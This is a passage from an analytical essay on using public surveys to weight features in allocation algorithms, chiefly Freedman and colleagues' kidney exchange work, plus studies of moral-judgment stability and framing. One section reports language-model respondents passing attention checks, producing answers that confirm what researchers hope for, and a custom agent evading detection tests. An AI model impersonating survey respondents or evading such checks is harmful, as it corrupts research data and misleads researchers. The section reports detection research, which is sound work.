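Even within the United States, people disagree about which facts are fair to use. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 Americans about eight facts that a bail algorithm might use, this time including race, gender and age. Respondents thought it largely fair to use the current charge and adult criminal record, less fair to use juvenile offences, and unfair to use race, gender or age. Liberals and conservatives put the eight in nearly the same order, but conservatives rated most of them as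 fairer to use. For juvenile misdemeanours, the researchers estimate a gap of about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale between "very liberal" and "very conservative" respondents, enough to move the rating from slightly unfair to slightly fair. This disagreement would barely show in a ranking of the features, but a designer who needs a list of permitted features has to decide whose ratings to follow.

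People who had attended a bail hearing also gave stricter answers. They rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower, though this doesn't show that attending a hearing changed their minds. Only about 48 of the 329 had been to one, even though the researchers had sought out people who had served on a jury, been victims of crime or been to prison. A sample chosen only to match the census would probably include fewer, and their answers would barely change the average.

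## A kidney exchange that breaks ties by survey

The ventilator and bail surveys produced lists of facts that people would allow to count. To allocate something, a designer also has to decide how much weight each fact should get and at what point the program should use it. Freedman and colleagues worked through every step for kidney exchange, from asking the public an open question to testing an algorithm on simulated patients.

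Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give them one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, so that each patient gets a kidney from the other's donor. Three or four pairs can also form a loop. Hospitals carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time, because a donor might otherwise back out once their own patient has a kidney. A large pool contains too many possible loops for a person to compare, so exchanges use software to search them.

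The software often finds several solutions with the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. Standard software picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to let the public's moral judgments decide instead.

### Choosing three features

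In the first survey, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each named four features that should count and four that should not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team then discarded anything the national exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people wanted to exclude than to include, which left eight categories.

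| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (life expectancy and quality of life after surgery) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude (such as mental preparation for surgery) | 6 | 0 |

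Freedman and colleagues kept the top three features because the count drops sharply after them, from 44 to 18. But the count measures how many people thought of a feature, and the ventilator surveys showed that people may strongly support a feature that few of them mention. Ranking features by the share of people mentioning them who wanted them to count would have produced a different list. Eight of the nine people who mentioned a patient's expected future wanted it to count, the same proportion as for age and a higher one than for general health. Nine answers are too few to support a ranking. Still, many people in the ventilator survey used age as a proxy for medical prospects, so a designer who keeps age but drops the expected future may be dropping what age stands for.

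### Eight patients and 8,092 choices

For the second survey, the researchers gave each feature two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis (drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list), and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, which gave 8,092 choices. They took seven minutes on average, but the fastest finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds a pair.

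To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient has a score, p, and the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A patient with a score of 3 would be chosen over a patient with a score of 1 three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 6 and 2 would give the same prediction. A program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, with the most popular patient's score fixed at 1.

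| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

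For the second and third patients in the table, the formula gives 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) = 0.70. The model therefore predicts that 70 people in 100 would choose the 30-year-old with cancer in remission over the 30-year-old who drank heavily. It also predicts that 60 in 100 would choose that heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drank and has no cancer.

These predictions are approximate because a few scores must fit many percentages. Freedman and colleagues give an invented example in which people choose patient a over b 63 per cent of the time, a over c 72 per cent and b over c 58 per cent. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent.

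Like the weights in the Moral Machine voting system, the scores reflect how reliably people choose a patient, not how much they care. The top patient scores more than four times as high as the same patient with cancer in remission, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important.

### Testing whether the penalties combine

Because the researchers estimated a separate score for each of the eight patients, anyone can check by hand whether an additive model would describe the choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, a feature with a fixed weight multiplies a patient's score by the same factor whatever the patient is otherwise like. (Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.) For a 30-year-old, heavy drinking alone reduces the score from 1 to 0.103, and cancer alone reduces it to 0.236. If the two penalties were independent, a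 30-year-old with both should score

0.103 × 0.236 = 0.024.

The estimated score is 0.036, about one and a half times the 0.024 that independent penalties would give. The difference would matter in a close contest, such as one against the 70-year-old with cancer who rarely drank, whose score is also 0.024. This patient would have an even chance if the penalties were independent, but has a 60 per cent chance under the estimated scores.

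Among older patients, however, people are less forgiving of heavy drinking in someone who also has cancer. Compared with a 70-year-old who has neither problem, drinking multiplies the score by 0.16 and cancer by 0.34. If the two penalties were independent, having both would multiply it by 0.056, but the estimate is 0.040.

One explanation for both results is that the six patients in the middle fit an additive model closely, and only the top and bottom patients depart from it. If the penalties were independent, one could calculate the top patient's score from the scores of patients with one or two disadvantages. The unrounded scores give 0.68 from drinking and cancer, 0.69 from age and cancer, and 0.64 from age and drinking. These values are close to one another but far below the top patient's score of 1. The same calculation for the bottom patient gives almost 0.004, but the estimated score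 is below 0.003.

The top and bottom patients are unusual because choosing between either of them and anyone else involves no trade-off. The top patient is at least as well placed as every rival on all three features, so people who disagree about how much drinking matters will still make the same choice. Such agreement raises the top patient's score and lowers the bottom patient's. The gap between 0.024 and 0.036 may therefore come from pooling people who weigh the features differently, and need not mean that any one person combines drinking and cancer in an unusual way. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores, so chance may also have contributed.

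Freedman and colleagues also fit an additive version, but their table seems to list several of its scores beside the wrong patients. Their algorithm used the separate scores.

### Using the scores only for ties

The adapted algorithm searches the pool twice. The first search ignores age, drinking and cancer and finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second considers only solutions with Q transplants and chooses the one whose recipients have the highest total score.

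A patient's profile therefore can't reduce the number of transplants in that round. In another of the paper's examples, the exchange can carry out a loop of three transplants or a swap of two, and the algorithm always chooses the three, whoever the patients are. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because respondents had never chosen between different numbers of people. Without it, the program would treat one patient with the top profile, who scores 1, rather than seven patients, one of each other kind, whose scores total 0.48.

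To test how much tie-breaking matters, the researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and half of the planned transplants failed, since real ones often fail at the last minute. Both algorithms matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard one matched every kind of patient at about that rate, whereas the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Ties must therefore be common enough for the survey to greatly affect who gets a kidney, even though it barely affects how many people do.

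Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs who were already at a disadvantage because they are hard to match: those where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Type O patients can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and only type AB patients can take one from a type AB donor. Easier pairs usually found a match under either algorithm. The public's disapproval could therefore prevent a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood from getting a transplant, but it would make little difference to one in an easily matched pair. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this uneven effect counts for or against such a system.

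### The order matters more than the numbers

Freedman and colleagues doubted that Bradley-Terry scores were the right weights, so they repeated the simulation with weights that kept the same order but fell from 1 to 0.993 in steps of 0.001. This could change who gets a kidney. Suppose the exchange can treat either the top and bottom patients or the second and third. The top and bottom patients have the higher total weight under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.340, but the second and third do under the equal steps, 1.997 to 1.993. In the simulations, both sets of weights and several others that kept the order produced very similar matches, so such conflicts must have been rare or cancelled out.

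This is reassuring about the statistics, since an imprecise score does little harm if the order is right. But the order also depends on choices the researchers made before anyone compared two patients.

Dropping dependents is one of them. Suppose the 70-year-old who rarely drank is raising a grandchild. The algorithm still puts the 30-year-old heavy drinker first, by 0.103 to 0.070, because it has no information about the grandchild. If 60 per cent of people would choose a patient with dependents over an otherwise identical patient without them, having dependents would multiply a patient's score by 1.5. The older patient would then score 0.105 and move ahead, provided that the effect of dependents was independent of the other features. Most respondents in the ventilator surveys did favour patients with dependents.

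The choice of ages has a similar effect. Respondents saw only patients aged 30 or 70, but a real exchange would also have to score everyone in between. If the penalty for age grew at a steady rate, a 50-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer would score about 0.26, ahead of everyone in the table except the top patient. If the program instead rounded every age to 30 or 70, a patient's score could fall by a factor of 14 from one birthday to the next.

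Respondents had also suggested "behavioural health" in general, and the researchers chose alcohol to represent it, at two levels far apart. People penalized five drinks a day more than skin cancer in remission, but Freedman and colleagues point out that the result might differ for drinking soda or for cancer that is not in remission. The penalty for alcohol is also ambiguous. Drinking can contribute to kidney disease, so some respondents may have held patients responsible for their illness, while others may have expected a heavy drinker's new kidney to fail sooner.

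Respondents in both surveys read about a waiting list rather than an exchange, and those in the second imagined allocating a single kidney. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor who gives a kidney to somebody else. Some people might think this gives all the patients an equal claim, but neither survey included a question about this.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say that features such as age would need more than two values and that the Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public. They also accept that leaving race out of the patient descriptions stops the algorithm from learning to use race directly but does not rule out subtler bias. They claim that this approach faces no fundamental technical obstacle, and the simulations support that claim. Justifying the choice of features and values is a harder problem, which better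 software won't solve.

### Giving minority views a share of the decisions

The adapted algorithm applies the majority's preference without exception, even when the public is divided. It always ranks the 30-year-old heavy drinker above the 70-year-old who rarely drank, though about 40 respondents in 100 would prefer the older patient.

In a follow-up, Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give such minorities some influence. She borrowed a model that economists use to estimate demand for competing products. It assumes that each person values a patient as follows:

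utility = β₁ × (is 30) + β₂ × (rarely drank) + β₃ × (has no cancer) + noise,

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The three weights differ from person to person and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Freedman used the original survey answers to estimate the average of each weight, how widely it varies, and whether people who care more about one feature also tend to care more about another. The earlier Bradley-Terry fit had pooled all the choices without regard to who made them. This model keeps each respondent's 28 answers together, which helps to distinguish disagreement between people from noise in one person's answers (a later study measured that noise directly by repeating questions).

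Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that pair's donated kidney. The weights represent the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not those of the donor. The scores still only break ties between solutions with the maximum number of transplants. The method resembles random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides everything, except that the program makes a new draw for each pair.

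Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations of each algorithm and judged the algorithms by the ranks of their recipients. A recipient's rank is the position of their kind of patient among the eight, from 1 (first) to 8 (last), according to the weights drawn for that donation.

| Algorithm | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| Treats all patients equally | 4.06 |
| One set of scores for everyone | 3.66 |
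| Weights drawn from the distribution | 3.24 |

All three versions matched about 62 per cent of patients. The version with a single set of scores almost always found a kidney for patients with the top profile. The new version still favoured them, but less strongly, and it sometimes put other patients first.

Freedman concludes that drawing weights satisfies the group's preferences better than the older algorithm does. But her measure favours the new algorithm, because it ranks each donation by the same random draw that the algorithm used to choose it. The older algorithm did not have those draws, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The results show that the method does what she designed it to do, but not that the respondents would prefer its decisions. Some might object that a patient's chances depend partly on whose opinions the computer happens to draw. A bell curve could also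 misrepresent a public split into two camps, since it would put many people in the middle, where there are few.

### What the American system does about public values

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs. Its kidney exchange has operated since 2010, according to OPTN (2023), and uses a table of points. In OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), every match earns 100 points. It earns another 150 if the patient has previously donated an organ, 100 if the patient was under 18 when they joined the exchange, and about 26 for each year the patient has waited. It earns another 2,000 if the patient's immune system would reject practically any donor's kidney. Drinking, cancer and dependents don't affect the points, and neither does age among adults.

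The exchange chooses the set of swaps with the highest total, so these points do more than break ties. A two-way swap that includes one of those very hard-to-match patients earns at least 2,200 points, while a three-way swap with no bonuses earns 300. The real program can therefore arrange one fewer transplant to help a patient who may never get another chance, which Freedman and colleagues' algorithm would not do.

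Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in most exchanges as "often opaque and set in an ad-hoc fashion by a committee". This is a little unfair to the American points table. In *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, Woodbury and Stewart set out the committee's reasons for the changes it proposed in 2015, which were open to public comment for two months. The network's researchers had re-run 136 past rounds of matching under 24 versions of the points. The committee also considered a more advanced system that could learn the points from data to meet the committee's goals, but postponed it, partly because it had not worked out how to explain the resulting priorities transparently in a written policy. However, nobody derived the points from a survey of public values.

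The network has come closer to such a survey for kidneys from deceased donors, which it allocates separately. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 431 people compared pairs of patient descriptions and rated how much more important one was than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. They ranked medical urgency highest and living near the donor's hospital lowest. About 65 per cent worked at transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were in the patient group, and 1 per cent were in the group for the general public and others. Larkin reminds the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". One version of the results gave the six groups of participants equal weight, so the few people in the general public group counted for a sixth of the total.

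A committee chose the features beforehand, and none concerned a patient's conduct. One participant commented that they would want to know whether a patient's behaviour had contributed to the urgency. In the Mechanical Turk survey, behavioural health was the second most common suggestion.

The committee used the responses to set initial weights for a new scoring system. According to *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025), it then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to adjust the weights towards its own goals, such as equal access for patients whose immune systems reject many donors. The committee could thus revise the weights drawn from participants after seeing how they would affect patients. Freedman and colleagues also simulated the effects of their weights, but they had no procedure for changing the weights in response.

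The new system for kidneys is not yet in use. At a board meeting in July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, said it had paused new work of this kind (OPTN, 2025). Many board members objected. HRSA first wanted to deal with organs going to patients out of the order set by the existing rules. Its *A Year in Review* (2026) confirms that the pause was to last until the network had corrected this problem, and the August update from HRSA (2026) does not mention a restart.

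## Kidney choices put to the same people again

Respondents in the original kidney survey judged each pair of patients once, so the survey could not show how many would have chosen differently a day later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their choices by asking them about the same pairs repeatedly for two weeks (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*). Three of these researchers had also worked on the original survey.

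The researchers ran two studies through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, with 30 people in the first and 82 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions. In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their elderly dependents, their weight and the hours they could work after the transplant. The program generated most pairs at random, but six appeared in every session, three with an obvious answer and three that the researchers expected to divide people. To make the repeats harder to recognize, the program varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

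### How often people changed their answers

Boerstler and colleagues measured *response stability* for each person and each repeated pair:

response stability = (times the person made their more frequent choice) / (times they judged the pair).

Suppose a respondent judges one pair 20 times, choosing patient A 15 times and patient B five times. Her stability is 15/20, or 75 per cent. The lowest possible stability is 50 per cent, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59 per cent over 20 answers, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual choice.

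People made their usual choice about 99 per cent of the time on the obvious pairs, and on average between 86 and 88 per cent of the time on the three divisive pairs in the second study. Boerstler and colleagues say in their summary that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10 to 18 per cent of the time, though their results for individual divisive pairs range from 10 to 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study always gave the same answer to each repeated pair. Two of a person's answers to the same pair, picked at random, will conflict more often than she departs from her usual choice. Someone who departs from it 14 per cent of the time will contradict herself in about 24 per cent of such comparisons (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

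Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered the same pair differently. On one divisive pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2 per cent of their answers to the repeated pairs.

A better explanation is that people wavered when the decision was difficult for them. The researchers inferred difficulty by fitting an additive model to each person's answers, rather than asking participants how hard they found each pair. They treated a pair as difficult if the model gave the two patients similar scores. On the divisive pairs, people's answers were less stable when the scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this link may be circular, because the repeated answers helped determine the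 model's weights. A person who kept switching between two patients would have pulled those patients' scores together.

Close choices also reveal the most about a person's weights. Suppose a respondent thinks that having one dependent should count as much as eight extra years of life. If one patient has a dependent and the other would gain 20 more years, she will pick the second, but so will everyone who values a dependent at less than 20 years. To find her own figure, a researcher has to show her gaps of seven or nine years, where she wavers. A single answer to such a pair is close to random, but ten answers are more useful because an even split suggests that she considers the two patients' claims about equal.

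A respondent who changes her answer may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case her underlying view hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, so a machine should at least be able to recognize such cases. They think surveys with 80 to 90 per cent stability are adequate for some purposes, but that nobody should base a kidney allocation policy on a study that did not check whether answers change. Their own samples were small, mostly American, and included only people with no stake in the decision.

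### Changed answers and changed rules

A person could waver on six difficult pairs without changing how she judges patients in general. To look for broader changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Models of simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule without error agreed about 88 per cent of the time. Fitting a model to so few answers therefore accounts for about 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between models of the same real person, which leaves about eight for real inconsistency.

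Models of two different people agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. People are probably more consistent than this small gap suggests, because the models of the same person each used only one session and so contained more error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same team, examined both kinds of change. Of its 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions out of a possible five. Participants chose between pairs of patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The study again found the link with difficulty, this time using weights fitted only to the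 pairs that did not repeat.

To measure *model stability*, Keswani and colleagues compared the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

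| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Use of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few, and on fewer over time |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more, but also relied on fewer over time |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Relied on many throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Relied on the most, with weights that kept shifting |

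The shifting weights in the last group are hard to interpret. The measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can never fall, and erratic answers would raise it even if the person's values stayed the same.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was less stable on both measures than for the group that was more stable on both. They also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased as participants answered more questions after the training session. The increase was significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. It was smaller in the other groups.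 Constant noise would have kept the error rate steady, so the way these people answered must have changed. They may have revised their values or become tired of the task.

### Which answer should a machine follow?

A respondent might penalize heavy drinking by two points in the first week and ignore it in the second. A system that follows her latest answers will ignore drinking. One that averages her answers will deduct one point, which matches her answer in neither week. A system could also wait for the view she holds after reflection, but her choices don't show whether she has reflected.

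Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why she changed. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, which would favour their later answers. If they were tired and taking a shortcut, their earlier answers would be a better guide. A little evidence supports the shortcut explanation. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and the fitted weights was largest in the two groups that simplified, probably because they still reported being influenced by features they hardly used. But the difference was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

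Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, provide better evidence on people's reasons, using trolley-style dilemmas. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six stories and asked whether someone in each should sacrifice one person to save five, then asked again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent of answers switched between "should" and "should not", crossing the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The figure ranged from 8 per cent for a story about a transplant to 20 per cent for one about gas. Each person saw the stories in the same order both times, so a change in order cannot explain the reversals.

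In a third round, people who had already reversed a judgment were more likely than others to reverse again, whereas one would expect changes made for good reasons to last. About 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about the stories or discussing them had changed their mind, but these people made only 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds. Asking about general principles may not produce more stable answers either. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, were about as unstable as judgments about dilemmas.

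When a person's answers change over a few days, averaging them seems a safer default than using the latest one, unless the person can say what changed their mind. Researchers would have to ask for those reasons, as they do in interviews, where some people revise their views while explaining them.

### Random noise and shared bias

A designer who wants one policy for everybody may not mind if individuals answer inconsistently, as long as their mistakes cancel out across the group, as Conitzer and colleagues expected. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer patient A, 400 prefer patient B, and everyone goes against their own preference 14 per cent of the time. On average, patient A will receive 600 × 0.86 + 400 × 0.14 = 572 votes. Patient A still wins, but by a smaller majority than people's actual preferences would give.

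This works only if both sides waver about equally. If A's supporters voted against their preference a quarter of the time and B's never did, A would get 450 votes and lose. Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals' stability ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, so the two sides could differ in this way. They add that averaging over a crowd doesn't help a tool meant to reflect one doctor's values.

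A bias that pushes answers in one direction is worse. Suppose 52 per cent of the public prefer patient A, but the wording of the question leads five in every 100 people to switch from A to B. The survey will then find about 47 per cent support for A. With 100 respondents, A would still come out ahead about a quarter of the time by chance. With 100,000, B would almost certainly come out ahead, and the small margin of error would make this wrong result look trustworthy.

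Wording affects moral judgments, though estimates of how much vary. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on *valence framing*, in which researchers describe the same facts in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If half of people approve of an action under one description, an effect of 0.22 would raise approval to about 59 per cent under the other (assuming that attitudes follow a bell curve), which is easily enough to reverse a close result.

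Other changes matter less. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge whether acts in 15 stories were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and found that the choice of word made only small differences. Earlier experiments in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found effects of both wording and order, but these were not always large and did not always appear.

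Most framing experiments give each wording to a different group, so they can't show how many people the wording affects. If approval is 50 per cent in one group and 59 per cent in the other, the wording may have moved nine people in 100 toward approval, or it may have moved 30 toward approval and 21 away from it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four kinds of framing on the same people. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

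Expertise may not protect people from these effects. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes an earlier experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed pairs of dilemmas in different orders. The order shifted professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's.

Order effects are easier to fix than wording effects, because a program can show each order to half of the respondents so that the effects roughly balance. There is no complete list of fair descriptions to choose from at random, but a researcher can try several and report how much the answers change.

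### Whether the answers come from people

Online surveys may also contain answers generated by language models. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent from a language model and tested it on the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive participants. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials. It could also infer the result a researcher hoped for and produce answers that confirmed it. If many such programs took a survey, their answers would share a bias.

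The checks in the kidney studies would probably not stop such a program. Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which someone gave the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed such checks to catch human error, and that language models can follow complex instructions reliably.

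Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a recruitment site that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can verify his results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and they published the reply themselves after the journal rejected it. Even so, the distinction matters, because Westwood showed that a program can complete a survey but didn't show how many are doing it.

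Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common the problem is. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that best separated people from agents. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions did. On seven recruitment platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, and was about 20 per cent on the Qualtrics panel. One custom-built agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

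Zhang and colleagues note that people who pasted in text or looked up answers could also fail. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in one Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Pasting is a particular concern for surveys that ask people to name morally relevant features in their own words, because a respondent may submit a language model's list. Before the recent alarm about AI, an investigation described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* traced many apparent bots to people abroad who filled in surveys for money, often with little English.

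The suspect responses changed the result when Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating, where higher means more ethical, was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Some of the removed responses may have come from people who use AI in surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

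The original kidney survey, published in 2020, predates language models that could do this convincingly, but anyone who repeats it now will need better checks. Discarding the least stable respondents could make matters worse, because it could remove people who struggle with the hard cases and keep programs that apply the same rule every time, which would score close to 100 per cent on response stability.

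## Interviews and indecision: whether feature weights describe how people judge

Asking people the same question repeatedly shows that they waver, but not what they were thinking. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* reports online interviews, held between January and July 2024, with 20 Americans who were asked to think aloud. Each imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

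After discussing which features should count, each interviewee judged three pairs of patients. The first pair involved a conflict between two features that the interviewee had called relevant, such as three dependents and one year of waiting against no dependents and seven years of waiting. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many participants had changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

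### The same feature for different reasons

Almost everyone mentioned age unprompted, usually reasoning that a younger patient would gain more years or cope better with surgery. Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. Opinions differed on most other features. Many wanted to count dependents because the kidney would then help more people, but one objected that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will look after the kidney.

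People who agreed that a feature should count often had different reasons. Some counted waiting time because a long wait made the transplant urgent, some because the patient had suffered for longer, and some because they thought a queue should be fair. Some counted past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would take care of a new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for becoming ill. Once the patient has quit, the drinking may matter only to people who hold the patient responsible. A survey that shows only heavy drinkers and light drinkers would assign drinking the same weight for both groups.

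Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, so this threshold came partly from the briefing.

While explaining their views, four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided they might indicate quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some said more information could change their decision. One person chose a patient with a dependent over a patient who would live ten years longer, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

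The interviews can't show how common each way of thinking is, because they covered only 20 people, 13 of them women and most of them liberal. Their explanations may also be incomplete, since many visitors to the Moral Sense Test could not explain their own judgments.

Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some suspected that they were biased, such as towards patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that a machine would be more impartial. Others feared that AI would lack empathy. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and so might rank priorities differently. Even a system that correctly predicts this person's choices might not satisfy them if it reaches those choices in a different way.

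### Two rules that a weighted sum misreads

One interviewee, P18, considered whether someone had dependents but not how many, since the suffering seemed enormous to P18 whether one child or two might lose a parent. Suppose P18 values having any dependents as much as ten extra years of life. The first dependent then counts for ten years and the second for none. An additive model with one weight per dependent must give both the same value, perhaps a compromise of five years each.

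The compromise gets both of these choices wrong:

- One patient has a dependent, and the other has none but would gain seven more years. P18 chooses the patient with the dependent (10 against 7), while the model chooses the other (5 against 7).
- One patient has two dependents, and the other has one but would gain three more years. P18 chooses the patient who would gain more years (0 against 3), while the model chooses the one with two dependents (5 against 3).

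This is easy to fix once somebody notices it, because the researcher can replace the number of dependents with a yes or no. Another interviewee, P4, had a rule that is harder to repair. P4 looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and turned to dependents "only if the first factor is close". Suppose that "close" means less than five years apart, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
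|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

A and B are close, so P4 prefers A, who has more dependents. B and C are also close, so P4 prefers B. But A and C are six years apart, so P4 prefers C. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

P4 would probably revise the rule after seeing this, and a hospital choosing among all three patients would need a revised version. But the rule could be revised in several ways, and P4 may care which one the hospital uses. If a program fits weights to P4's answers, P4 has no say in which revision is used.

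Some of the evidence against additive models is weaker than it looks. One interviewee reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways. The researchers take this as a sign that a feature's weight depends on the other features. But a fixed weight could give the same impression, because a small advantage in waiting time decides the choice when the patients are otherwise equal and doesn't change it when another feature outweighs it. When shown five descriptions of ways to decide, most interviewees also said that adding and comparing weights was closest to what they did. They could say which features weighed more but could not give precise weights.

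### Modelling the steps people describe

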